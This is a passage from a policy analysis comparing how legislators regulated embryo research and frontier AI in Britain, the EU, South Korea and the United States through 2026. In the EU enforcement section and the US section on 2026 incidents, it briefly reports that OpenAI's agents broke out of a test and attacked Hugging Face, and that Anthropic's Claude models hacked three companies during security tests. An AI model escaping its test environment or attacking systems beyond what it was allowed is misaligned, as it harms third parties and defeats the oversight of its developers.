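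The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing the question again and planned to publish its findings in autumn 2026. It brought together more than 100 people, broadly representative of the population, to discuss the options. It has also asked Parliament to deal with embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells. These models increasingly resemble real embryos but fall outside the Act. The Council does not want Parliament simply to treat them as embryos, because a similar interpretation in Australia effectively stopped the research there.

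### Why the limit lasted

The limit has lasted partly because a number of days is easy to enforce. An inspector can check a date in a laboratory's records, whereas a Danish climate minister could declare her own plan adequate and others could dispute it. Germany's equally clear 1990 law, which bans destructive research on embryos, has also lasted, so clarity seems to help a rule survive whether it is strict or permissive.

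Good advice alone does not explain the outcome either. American expert panels recommended a 14-day limit in 1979 and 1994, but Congress never enacted one. Since 1996 it has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, which leaves the regulation of privately funded laboratories largely to the states. By then abortion had become a dispute between the American parties, and embryo research became part of it. In Britain, MPs still voted for Powell's ban seven months after the Warnock report was published. The report was valuable because it gave ministers a complete scheme, which the voluntary authority tried out for several years before Parliament voted on it.

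The scientists' support for regulation probably mattered more. They had good reason to fear a ban, and licensing was much better for them than that. Licensed researchers have had a reason to defend the Act ever since, because it protects their work from prosecution and gives the public some reassurance about it.

It also helped that the limit demanded almost no sacrifice at first, because for 26 years it prohibited something nobody could do. Congress similarly banned genetic discrimination when few employers were using genetic tests. The limit has held researchers back only since 2016, and within nine years the regulator was asking for a change, so its long survival is weaker evidence of durability than it seems. Still, no laboratory has a legal way around the limit, and no government has yet proposed changing it.

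Little money was at stake in 1990, when about 6,000 patients a year had IVF and most clinics belonged to the National Health Service or to the doctors who ran them. By 2023 there were more than 52,000 patients. Patients now pay privately for 73 per cent of treatment, and many clinics belong to large commercial groups. This growth has put little pressure on the 14-day limit, because clinics transfer or freeze embryos within about a week, but it has put a good deal on the Authority. The Authority cannot fine a clinic and has no power over many online fertility services, a complaint made in HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026). Its main penalty is to suspend or remove a licence, which can disrupt treatment for the patients it is trying to protect.

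The Authority asked for new powers in 2023. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the Conservative spokesman, the Earl of Effingham, called the Authority's proposals "measured and pragmatic" and said that the embryo's special status still had cross-party support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Later that month his party voted against the seventh carbon budget. The Liberal Democrats also wanted the embryo law reformed. The Labour minister agreed that it needed updating, but said that the government had no time for it in the current session. No party was campaigning against the Act, but none had much to gain from finding time to reform it.

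## AI laws passed with broad majorities in the European Union and South Korea

The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act that December by 260 votes to 1. No disaster prompted either law. Britain limited embryo research to 14 days before any laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long, but European and Korean legislators had to regulate a technology that millions of people were already using and that kept changing while they drafted the laws.

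In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to them. Members of the Parliament (MEPs) sit in party groups that cross national borders, but these groups do not divide into a government and an opposition in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent to a cross-party law is one that the two largest groups, the centre-right European People's Party and the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, both support.

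### A law about products

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and campaign groups to advise it on AI. They published voluntary ethics guidelines the following year. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that it had weakened the "red lines" he had helped to draft.

The European Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021, modelled on European product-safety rules, under which a manufacturer must show that a toy or a lift is safe before selling it. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. It put strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and few or none on most others.

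This approach avoided an argument about whether AI in general was dangerous. It also made the law a single-market measure, which governments can pass in the Council by a qualified majority, so no country could veto it alone. Companies would get one set of rules instead of up to 27. American refrigerant manufacturers had wanted a federal law for much the same reason.

### What ChatGPT changed

The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their use, but a general-purpose model has no particular use until somebody gives it one. Governments had noticed this gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days after the release, they adopted a position in the Council that mostly left the Commission to work out rules for such models later.

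The Parliament went further in June 2023, voting 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that put duties on the models themselves. According to HowTheyVote.eu's record of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, systems like ChatGPT would also have to disclose that AI had generated their content.

ChatGPT was a demonstration rather than a triggering crisis, because it had not caused large, visible harm. The Commission had proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot explain why the EU legislated on AI, though it largely explains why the Act covers frontier models. In Kingdon's terms, a solution was already moving through the institutions when a new problem appeared, and legislators joined the two.

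By then France and Germany had promising AI developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models. In December, negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. All 27 governments approved the text in February 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024).

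The Parliament's final vote on 13 March was 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. Between the two votes, the Act gained support on the right and lost it on the left. According to HowTheyVote.eu, the far-right Identity and Democracy group went from 17 votes in favour to 41, while The Left went from 14 in favour and 2 against to 4 in favour and 21 against. The most likely reason is that the Parliament's 2023 text banned AI for biometric surveillance outright, while the final law only limits how the police may use it. The party groups seem to have disagreed much more about police surveillance than about frontier models.

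Afterwards politicians competed for credit. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, wrote "Democracy one, Lobby zero", and the Socialists and Democrats claimed to be the main reason the law had passed. Evidently the parties thought regulation was popular, as British parties had thought climate policy was in 2008.

### Duties on the most capable models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material used to train it. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also do the following:

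- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm;
- report serious incidents to the authorities;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

These harms include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

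The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common rule of thumb estimates that number, *C*, as

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and falls just inside the rule.

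The threshold measures how much computing a developer used. This is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and developers get more from the same computing every year. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold, or designate a model that falls below it, without a new law.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers with help from the Act's Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can formally alert the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to, and it chooses the panel's members. The panel therefore has less leverage than Britain's Climate Change Committee, which publishes a yearly report that ministers must answer in public. But the panel can direct attention to a particular company's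 model, while the British committee mostly assesses the government.

### The Omnibus of 2026

European leaders began having doubts within months of the vote. Two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, had warned in reports that Europe was falling behind economically. In November 2024 the heads of government called for a "simplification revolution" in EU law, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2025 the leaders of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act.

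That November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would delay most of the duties for high-risk systems. The official reason was that companies needed technical standards to show that their systems complied, and the standards were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
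|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk systems inside products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk rules. Machinery now has to meet only its own safety law, though the Commission can add AI requirements to that law. A feature that only assists the user no longer automatically counts as a safety component. The Omnibus also added one new prohibition, which followed a harm with identifiable victims. From December 2026, nobody may sell AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the system has adequate safeguards against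 it. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, traces the ban on "nudification" to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

The Parliament approved its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. In June it passed the final text by only 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The groups' votes, taken from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* and the same site's record of the 2024 vote, were as follows (for, against, abstaining):

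| Group | AI Act, 2024 | Omnibus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 153, 1, 4 | 167, 0, 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129, 0, 1 | 114, 4, 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 80, 2, 7 | 57, 0, 11 |
| Greens | 58, 6, 0 | 35, 2, 9 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 38, 8, 13 | 13, 0, 62 |
| Identity and Democracy (2024), Patriots (2026) | 41, 1, 11 | 20, 6, 51 |
| The Left | 4, 21, 4 | 8, 31, 2 |

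Pisonero Hernández reports that the Conservatives and Reformists abstained because they thought the Omnibus did too little to simplify the rules, and the other right-wing groups had the same complaint. The abstentions were therefore not a sign of sympathy for the original Act. On the left, the Greens complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but most of them voted for the text.

Many right-wing MEPs who had voted for regulation in 2024 were asking for less of it two years later. The People's Party chose a centrist deal on AI, but it and the three groups to its right now hold 377 of the Parliament's 718 seats, so they could weaken the Act further without any votes from the centre or left. They used such a majority in November 2025 to cut back the rules on companies' sustainability reporting.

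Arba Kokalari, the Swedish member of the People's Party who helped lead the negotiations, told the European Parliament that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Her description fits the high-risk rules, which would have affected banks, hospitals and employers across Europe, but not the rules on general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended text, finds that the amendments did not roll back anything already in force. The duties left intact fall mostly on a few American companies, which have no constituency in the Parliament.

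### First use of the Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and order changes. In an extreme case it can restrict a model, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In July, before the powers arrived, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic admitted that its Claude models had hacked three companies during security tests. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both developers had told the Commission before they told the public.

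The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is more likely to be right because his firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office. Some questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

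On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained why in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. She said the Commission could open investigations next.

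Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents were being tested. The Commission can reply that the duty to reduce systemic risk expressly covers risks that arise during a model's development. If the narrow reading prevails, the EU can regulate a frontier model only after the developer has finished it, and the worst incidents of 2026 occurred before that point.

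In late November the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two MEPs urged the Commission to use the rest of its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Three months of questions is a slow response to agents that attack other companies. But the Commission could demand answers within weeks of the attacks because the law already existed. The law had taken more than five years to go from proposal in 2021 to enforcement.

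### South Korea merges 19 bills

South Korean legislators had already failed once to pass an AI law when a new Assembly took office in May 2024. Its members introduced 19 AI bills, which the science and technology committee combined into one. The committee approved the combined bill unanimously on 26 November, according to the law firm Yulchon.

A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly overturned the declaration within hours and impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, and repealed a law on mobile phone subsidies the same afternoon, as Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* reported. The next day the opposition impeached the acting president too, with almost no support from the governing party.

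The opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats, so at least 68 of the governing party's 108 members must have voted for the AI law. The crisis cannot explain their agreement, because the committee had reached it before the crisis began. The president's veto is a more plausible influence. Yoon had rejected more than 20 bills passed by the opposition majority, so in November anyone who wanted an AI law needed a text that both sides could accept. The Korean parties did not fear the status quo as American politicians feared the collapse of Social Security, but they also had to give up much less to compromise.

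### What the Korean Act requires

Much of the Act promotes AI. The Act requires the science ministry to write a plan every three years for developing the technology and the industry, according to Foley & Lardner's *South Korea National Assembly Passes New AI Bill*. It also supports research, data infrastructure, industrial clusters and small companies (OECD, 2026), and provides for an AI Safety Institute.

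The regulatory part puts duties on three kinds of companies. Those that offer generative AI must tell users they are using AI and label its output. Those that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must manage its risks, be able to explain its results, protect users and keep a person in charge. Developers of very large systems must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and monitor safety incidents. The government's implementing decree sets the threshold for these systems at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Unlike the European Act, the Korean one bans no uses of AI.

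The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised to impose no fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A frontier developer would hardly notice it, so compliance depends mostly on companies' concern for their reputations and their relations with the ministry.

The Act has already survived a change of president. Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the election in June 2025, and his government let the law take effect on schedule. The Assembly merged nine more bills into a first amendment that December, largely to give a legal basis to initiatives announced since the Act passed, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). This is only weak evidence that the Act will last, because Lee's party had voted for it and its rules had not yet placed much of a burden on anyone.

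### Why so few legislators objected

Including industrial support in the same law helped in South Korea, because a legislator who voted against regulating AI would also have voted against helping Korean companies to build it. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s Evolving AI Regulations* describes a country trying to regulate AI while keeping its own technology firms competitive. The EU's AI Act contains little comparable support, so industrial support cannot explain both majorities.

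Both laws left difficult details for later. The Korean Assembly left the threshold for large systems to a government decree. The EU left standards bodies to define the content of the high-risk duties. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts in 2025, was left to set out much of what frontier developers must do. Legislators could vote for the laws more easily because each could imagine the details they preferred. In the EU, the missing standards later became the reason for delay. Sweden's parties had similarly agreed on a climate target before they settled the price of fuel.

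The shortage of domestic frontier developers probably mattered most for the rules on large models. Three EU governments resisted those rules in 2023, including the two with the most promising developers, and won concessions. South Korea has capable AI companies such as Naver and LG, but the threshold in its law was probably above anything they had trained. Legislators in both places could regulate frontier AI while expecting foreign companies to pay most of the cost, which is the cost-shifting Alan Jacobs described in pension policy. American legislators cannot do this in frontier AI bills.

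### A limit or a procedure?

The European bans are long-horizon limits because they have no end date, and the EU has so far added to them. Neither the EU's law nor South Korea's sets such a limit for frontier models. A developer may train a model of any size or capability, provided it tests the model, writes down the risks and takes steps to reduce them. The developer needs no licence, unlike a British laboratory that studies human embryos.

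Requiring procedures instead of setting a fixed limit is easier to defend for AI than for embryo research. The British Parliament could set a 14-day limit because people broadly understood what develops in an embryo and when. Nobody can yet say which measurable property of an AI model makes it too dangerous to build, and a fixed limit on computing power would soon be out of date. Requiring developers to test and report should produce some of the knowledge needed to set a limit later.

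A procedure commits a company to very little if the company also judges the results. Developers who sign the European code of practice set their own limit for unacceptable risk and promise not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. The open letter of November 2026 objected that the most demanding duties rest on such declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. The Commission is setting up secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it ever orders a model off the market because of those tests, the order would show developers what level of risk the EU considers unacceptable.

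## Frontier AI bills in the United States

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law setting binding safety requirements for frontier AI developers, although most of the leading developers are American. Members of both parties had written bills that would set such requirements, and a few states had passed their own laws. Much of the debate in Washington has been about whether a federal law should override the state laws.

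### The Senate protects state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. They put the moratorium in their budget bill, which could pass the Senate by a simple majority, without Democratic votes. It failed because other Republicans opposed it. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that a majority of Republican governors signed a letter against the moratorium.

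Senators first tried to save the moratorium on state AI regulation by cutting it to five years and applying it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal money, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported. After that compromise collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, on an amendment by the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Marsha Blackburn (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Ted Cruz, who had proposed the moratorium, voted to remove it. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* names the Republican Thom Tillis as the only senator who voted to keep it.

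The margin exaggerates how much senators agreed. Once the compromise had failed, supporters of the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting for it. The vote also left the states alone and did not commit anyone to a federal rule. But even with control of both chambers and the White House, Republicans could not override state AI laws without offering something in their place.

President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)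 reports the response of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, that only Congress can override a state law in this way.

Lawsuits can help push a state to change a law even without a court ruling, though. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, since Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it.

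### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed the first major frontier AI bill, SB 1047, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue developers whose models caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. He objected that it singled out models for their size regardless of how they were used, and he asked a group of experts to advise on an alternative.

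Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, and former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group. In June 2025 they recommended that developers disclose how they test their models, that outsiders be able to check the results, that employees be able to report dangers safely, and that the state collect reports of incidents. Wiener adapted his next bill, SB 53, to their advice, and Newsom signed it that September.

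SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. It protects employees who reveal dangers. It omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and gives no official the power to halt a model.

The experts gave Governor Newsom, who had vetoed one bill, a respectable reason to sign another, much weaker one. They were probably influential partly because he had chosen them himself. Their work ended with the report, so California has no equivalent of Britain's Climate Change Committee to tell legislators each year whether the law is working.

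Democrats hold about three-quarters of the seats in each chamber of California's legislature, so neither bill needed Republican votes. New York provides better evidence of cross-party support. Its Senate passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, by 58 to 1 in June 2025. Democrats had 41 seats, so at least 17 Republicans voted for it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027.

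Illinois passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, shortly before a federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California and New York had passed their laws before that year's incidents with AI agents, which makes them the clearest American cases of regulating frontier AI before a crisis. All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures.

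Utah, a Republican state, came close to requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, proposed the bill, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate after the White House told the Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Defying the White House on AI evidently did not end Fiefia's political career. In June he won a primary against a sitting Republican state senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, though local primaries depend on many things.

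### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, joined by two more House members from each party. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper judged in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could override all three state frontier laws. A letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states opposed the block, and industry, civil society and labour groups found other faults with the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

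The sponsors spent seven weeks rewriting the June draft's provisions on the Commerce Department and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which is therefore a revised part of that draft rather than a competing bill. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* describes how one consumer group opposed the draft and then endorsed the new bill because its preemption clause was narrower. The clause stops states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. People have continued to confuse the two texts. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Fiefia criticised the FRONTIER Act in December for a three-year freeze, which was in the June draft. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers less but has no end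 date.

The duties increase with the size of the developer, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks at release, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and have an independent auditor check this every year.
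- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion must also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The thresholds leave two gaps. A company could spend $3 billion developing a model and, if it had little or nothing to sell, avoid the framework and the yearly audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lets the government raise the thresholds but never lower them. If dangerous models come to need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the rules to them, whereas the European Commission can designate such a model itself.

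The licensed bodies would apply an unusual standard. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. If *b* is the benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *h* the harm it would do, the natural reading is that a model passes when

*b* > *ph*.

A model that promises $100 billion in benefits and has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected harm is $50 billion. Few people would license a nuclear power station on those terms. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of such damage, and the developer would hire the body that makes the estimate. The sponsors foresaw this conflict of interest. The body would have to prove its independence from the industry to get a licence, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether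 that independence was real.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable if the Secretary finds that the danger remains. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and then in court. A developer that ignored the order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

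This power would limit the government as well as developers, because no federal official could restrict a model for such a risk in any other way. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so the FRONTIER Act would set rules for something the government was already doing. Those rules would help only if the Secretary were willing to act, and President Trump, who appoints the Secretary, called the danger from AI a hoax in September.

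### The other federal proposals

The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a stricter bill in September 2025. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for refusing at $1 million a day or more. The government would do the testing itself, which would avoid the conflict of interest in the FRONTIER Act, but it would need staff who understand frontier models as well as the companies' engineers do. The bill went to a committee the day it was introduced, and no later action has been recorded.

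In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the most far-reaching of the bills. It would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Developers would then need the department's approval before releasing a model. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard.

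The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and bar developers from modifying or fine-tuning them. Read literally, that would stop a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault. The pause would also cover systems with "precursor" characteristics, which include the ability to deceive people (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Some existing models arguably have that ability. Congress could fix these drafting problems, but the bill's main effect so far may be to make the FRONTIER Act look moderate.

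Anthropic wrote its own draft bill and showed it to congressional offices in October. Like the FRONTIER Act, it requires testing, disclosure and outside evaluation, and its threshold for catastrophic harm is almost the same. It would let only a federal judge in Washington suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and would expressly forbid every other part of the government to do so. Anthropic had obvious reasons to prefer a judge after its forced suspension in June and an earlier ban from the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. In June the company had defended the states' authority "absent a strong federal law", so its two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law.

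The only national agreement developers have made is voluntary. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump in which they mostly promised to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord leaves room for later regulation, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, but Trump has described his approach as "self-policing".

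| Proposal | Whom it binds | For how long | Who could halt a model | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers above a computing threshold | Testing starts within 90 days of enactment | Energy Department tests come before any release | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | No end date; suspensions of 45 or 90 days | Commerce Secretary, with court review | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats at introduction |
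| Sanders–Casar bill | Developers at or above 10²⁵ operations | Pause until rules exist; permanent ban on superintelligence | New federal department | Independent and Democrats |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | No period reported | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | None yet |
| White House accord | Six companies, by choice | As long as they keep to it | The companies themselves | Trump and six chief executives |

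### Were the incidents of 2026 a crisis?

The companies that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked in 2026 had to investigate and repair the damage. But nobody reported any deaths, or losses anywhere near the $1 billion that the FRONTIER Act treats as catastrophic, so the incidents were not a triggering crisis.

The incidents were a stronger warning than the earlier forecasts, because the behaviour people had feared had now occurred outside a laboratory. They could count as a near miss if the agents had almost caused a disaster. The agents entered real systems, and a hospital or a power grid might have suffered far more than a software company, but nobody has shown that the agents came close to attacking either.

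The incidents also came too late to explain the main bills. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced theirs the previous autumn, and the draft that became the FRONTIER Act was public in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. They may have affected the Act's details. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in the final bill, which the sponsors introduced within days of the first disclosures. ChatGPT had affected the European AI Act in much the same way.

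Congress became much more active on AI in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that it could threaten humanity. Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill, and their letter cited the "rogue AI agent swarms". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several other bipartisan efforts that month. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, promoted a bill that would require developers to include a "kill switch" to shut a system down. Members of both parties were also founding a group to work on federal rules and represent small AI companies.

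None of this produced a vote. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the House left for a six-week recess that ran past the election. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported on 16 September that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone. Solender observes that Congress now passes large bipartisan laws most often in response to crises, citing the infrastructure law of 2021 and the gun law of 2022. The warnings of 2026 prompted bills and letters, but the Speaker could ignore them with little immediate consequence.

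### What voters want, and who pays for campaigns

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Respondents could also say they were equally concerned and excited. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Republicans held power at the time, which probably explains much of that gap.

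By September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to an AP-NORC poll. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in an exit poll at the November midterms, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Supporters of frontier AI bills should be careful with that last figure, because the question combined two issues. Data centres affect household electricity bills and local land, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. Candidates in both parties also campaigned on lost jobs and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Voters who want something done about AI may be thinking mostly of harms they can already see. It is harder to win votes by preventing a catastrophe,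 as Healy and Malhotra's work on disaster spending would predict.

AI companies and their investors have funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who want light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. This serves Anthropic's interest as well as its stated principles, because a law that bound all its rivals would let it be cautious without falling behind them. Scott Wiener won a San Francisco seat in Congress in November despite the money from opponents of stricter regulation.

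### The case against regulating now

Trump's main argument is competition with China. In September he described superintelligence as a race in which the winner takes everything, and said the United States was far ahead. If he is right about the stakes, even a short delay could do serious harm. This is a serious objection to the Sanders–Casar pause, which would stop American developers whether or not Chinese ones stopped too. The new department would have to seek an international ban, but the pause would take effect without one. The objection is much weaker against duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents, since companies that spend billions on their models can do both without stopping work.

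The administration has also been less consistent about the race than its speeches suggest. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to records released by a Republican committee chairman. None had shipped by then. But a government whose greatest fear was losing its lead would be unlikely to have approved the sales.

Opponents also say it is too early to know what the rules should be. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors can answer that the bill requires developers to follow procedures they largely write themselves, and leaves the minimum standards to regulations that officials can update. This is a fair reply, but the same flexibility lets a company set itself a low standard and meet it.

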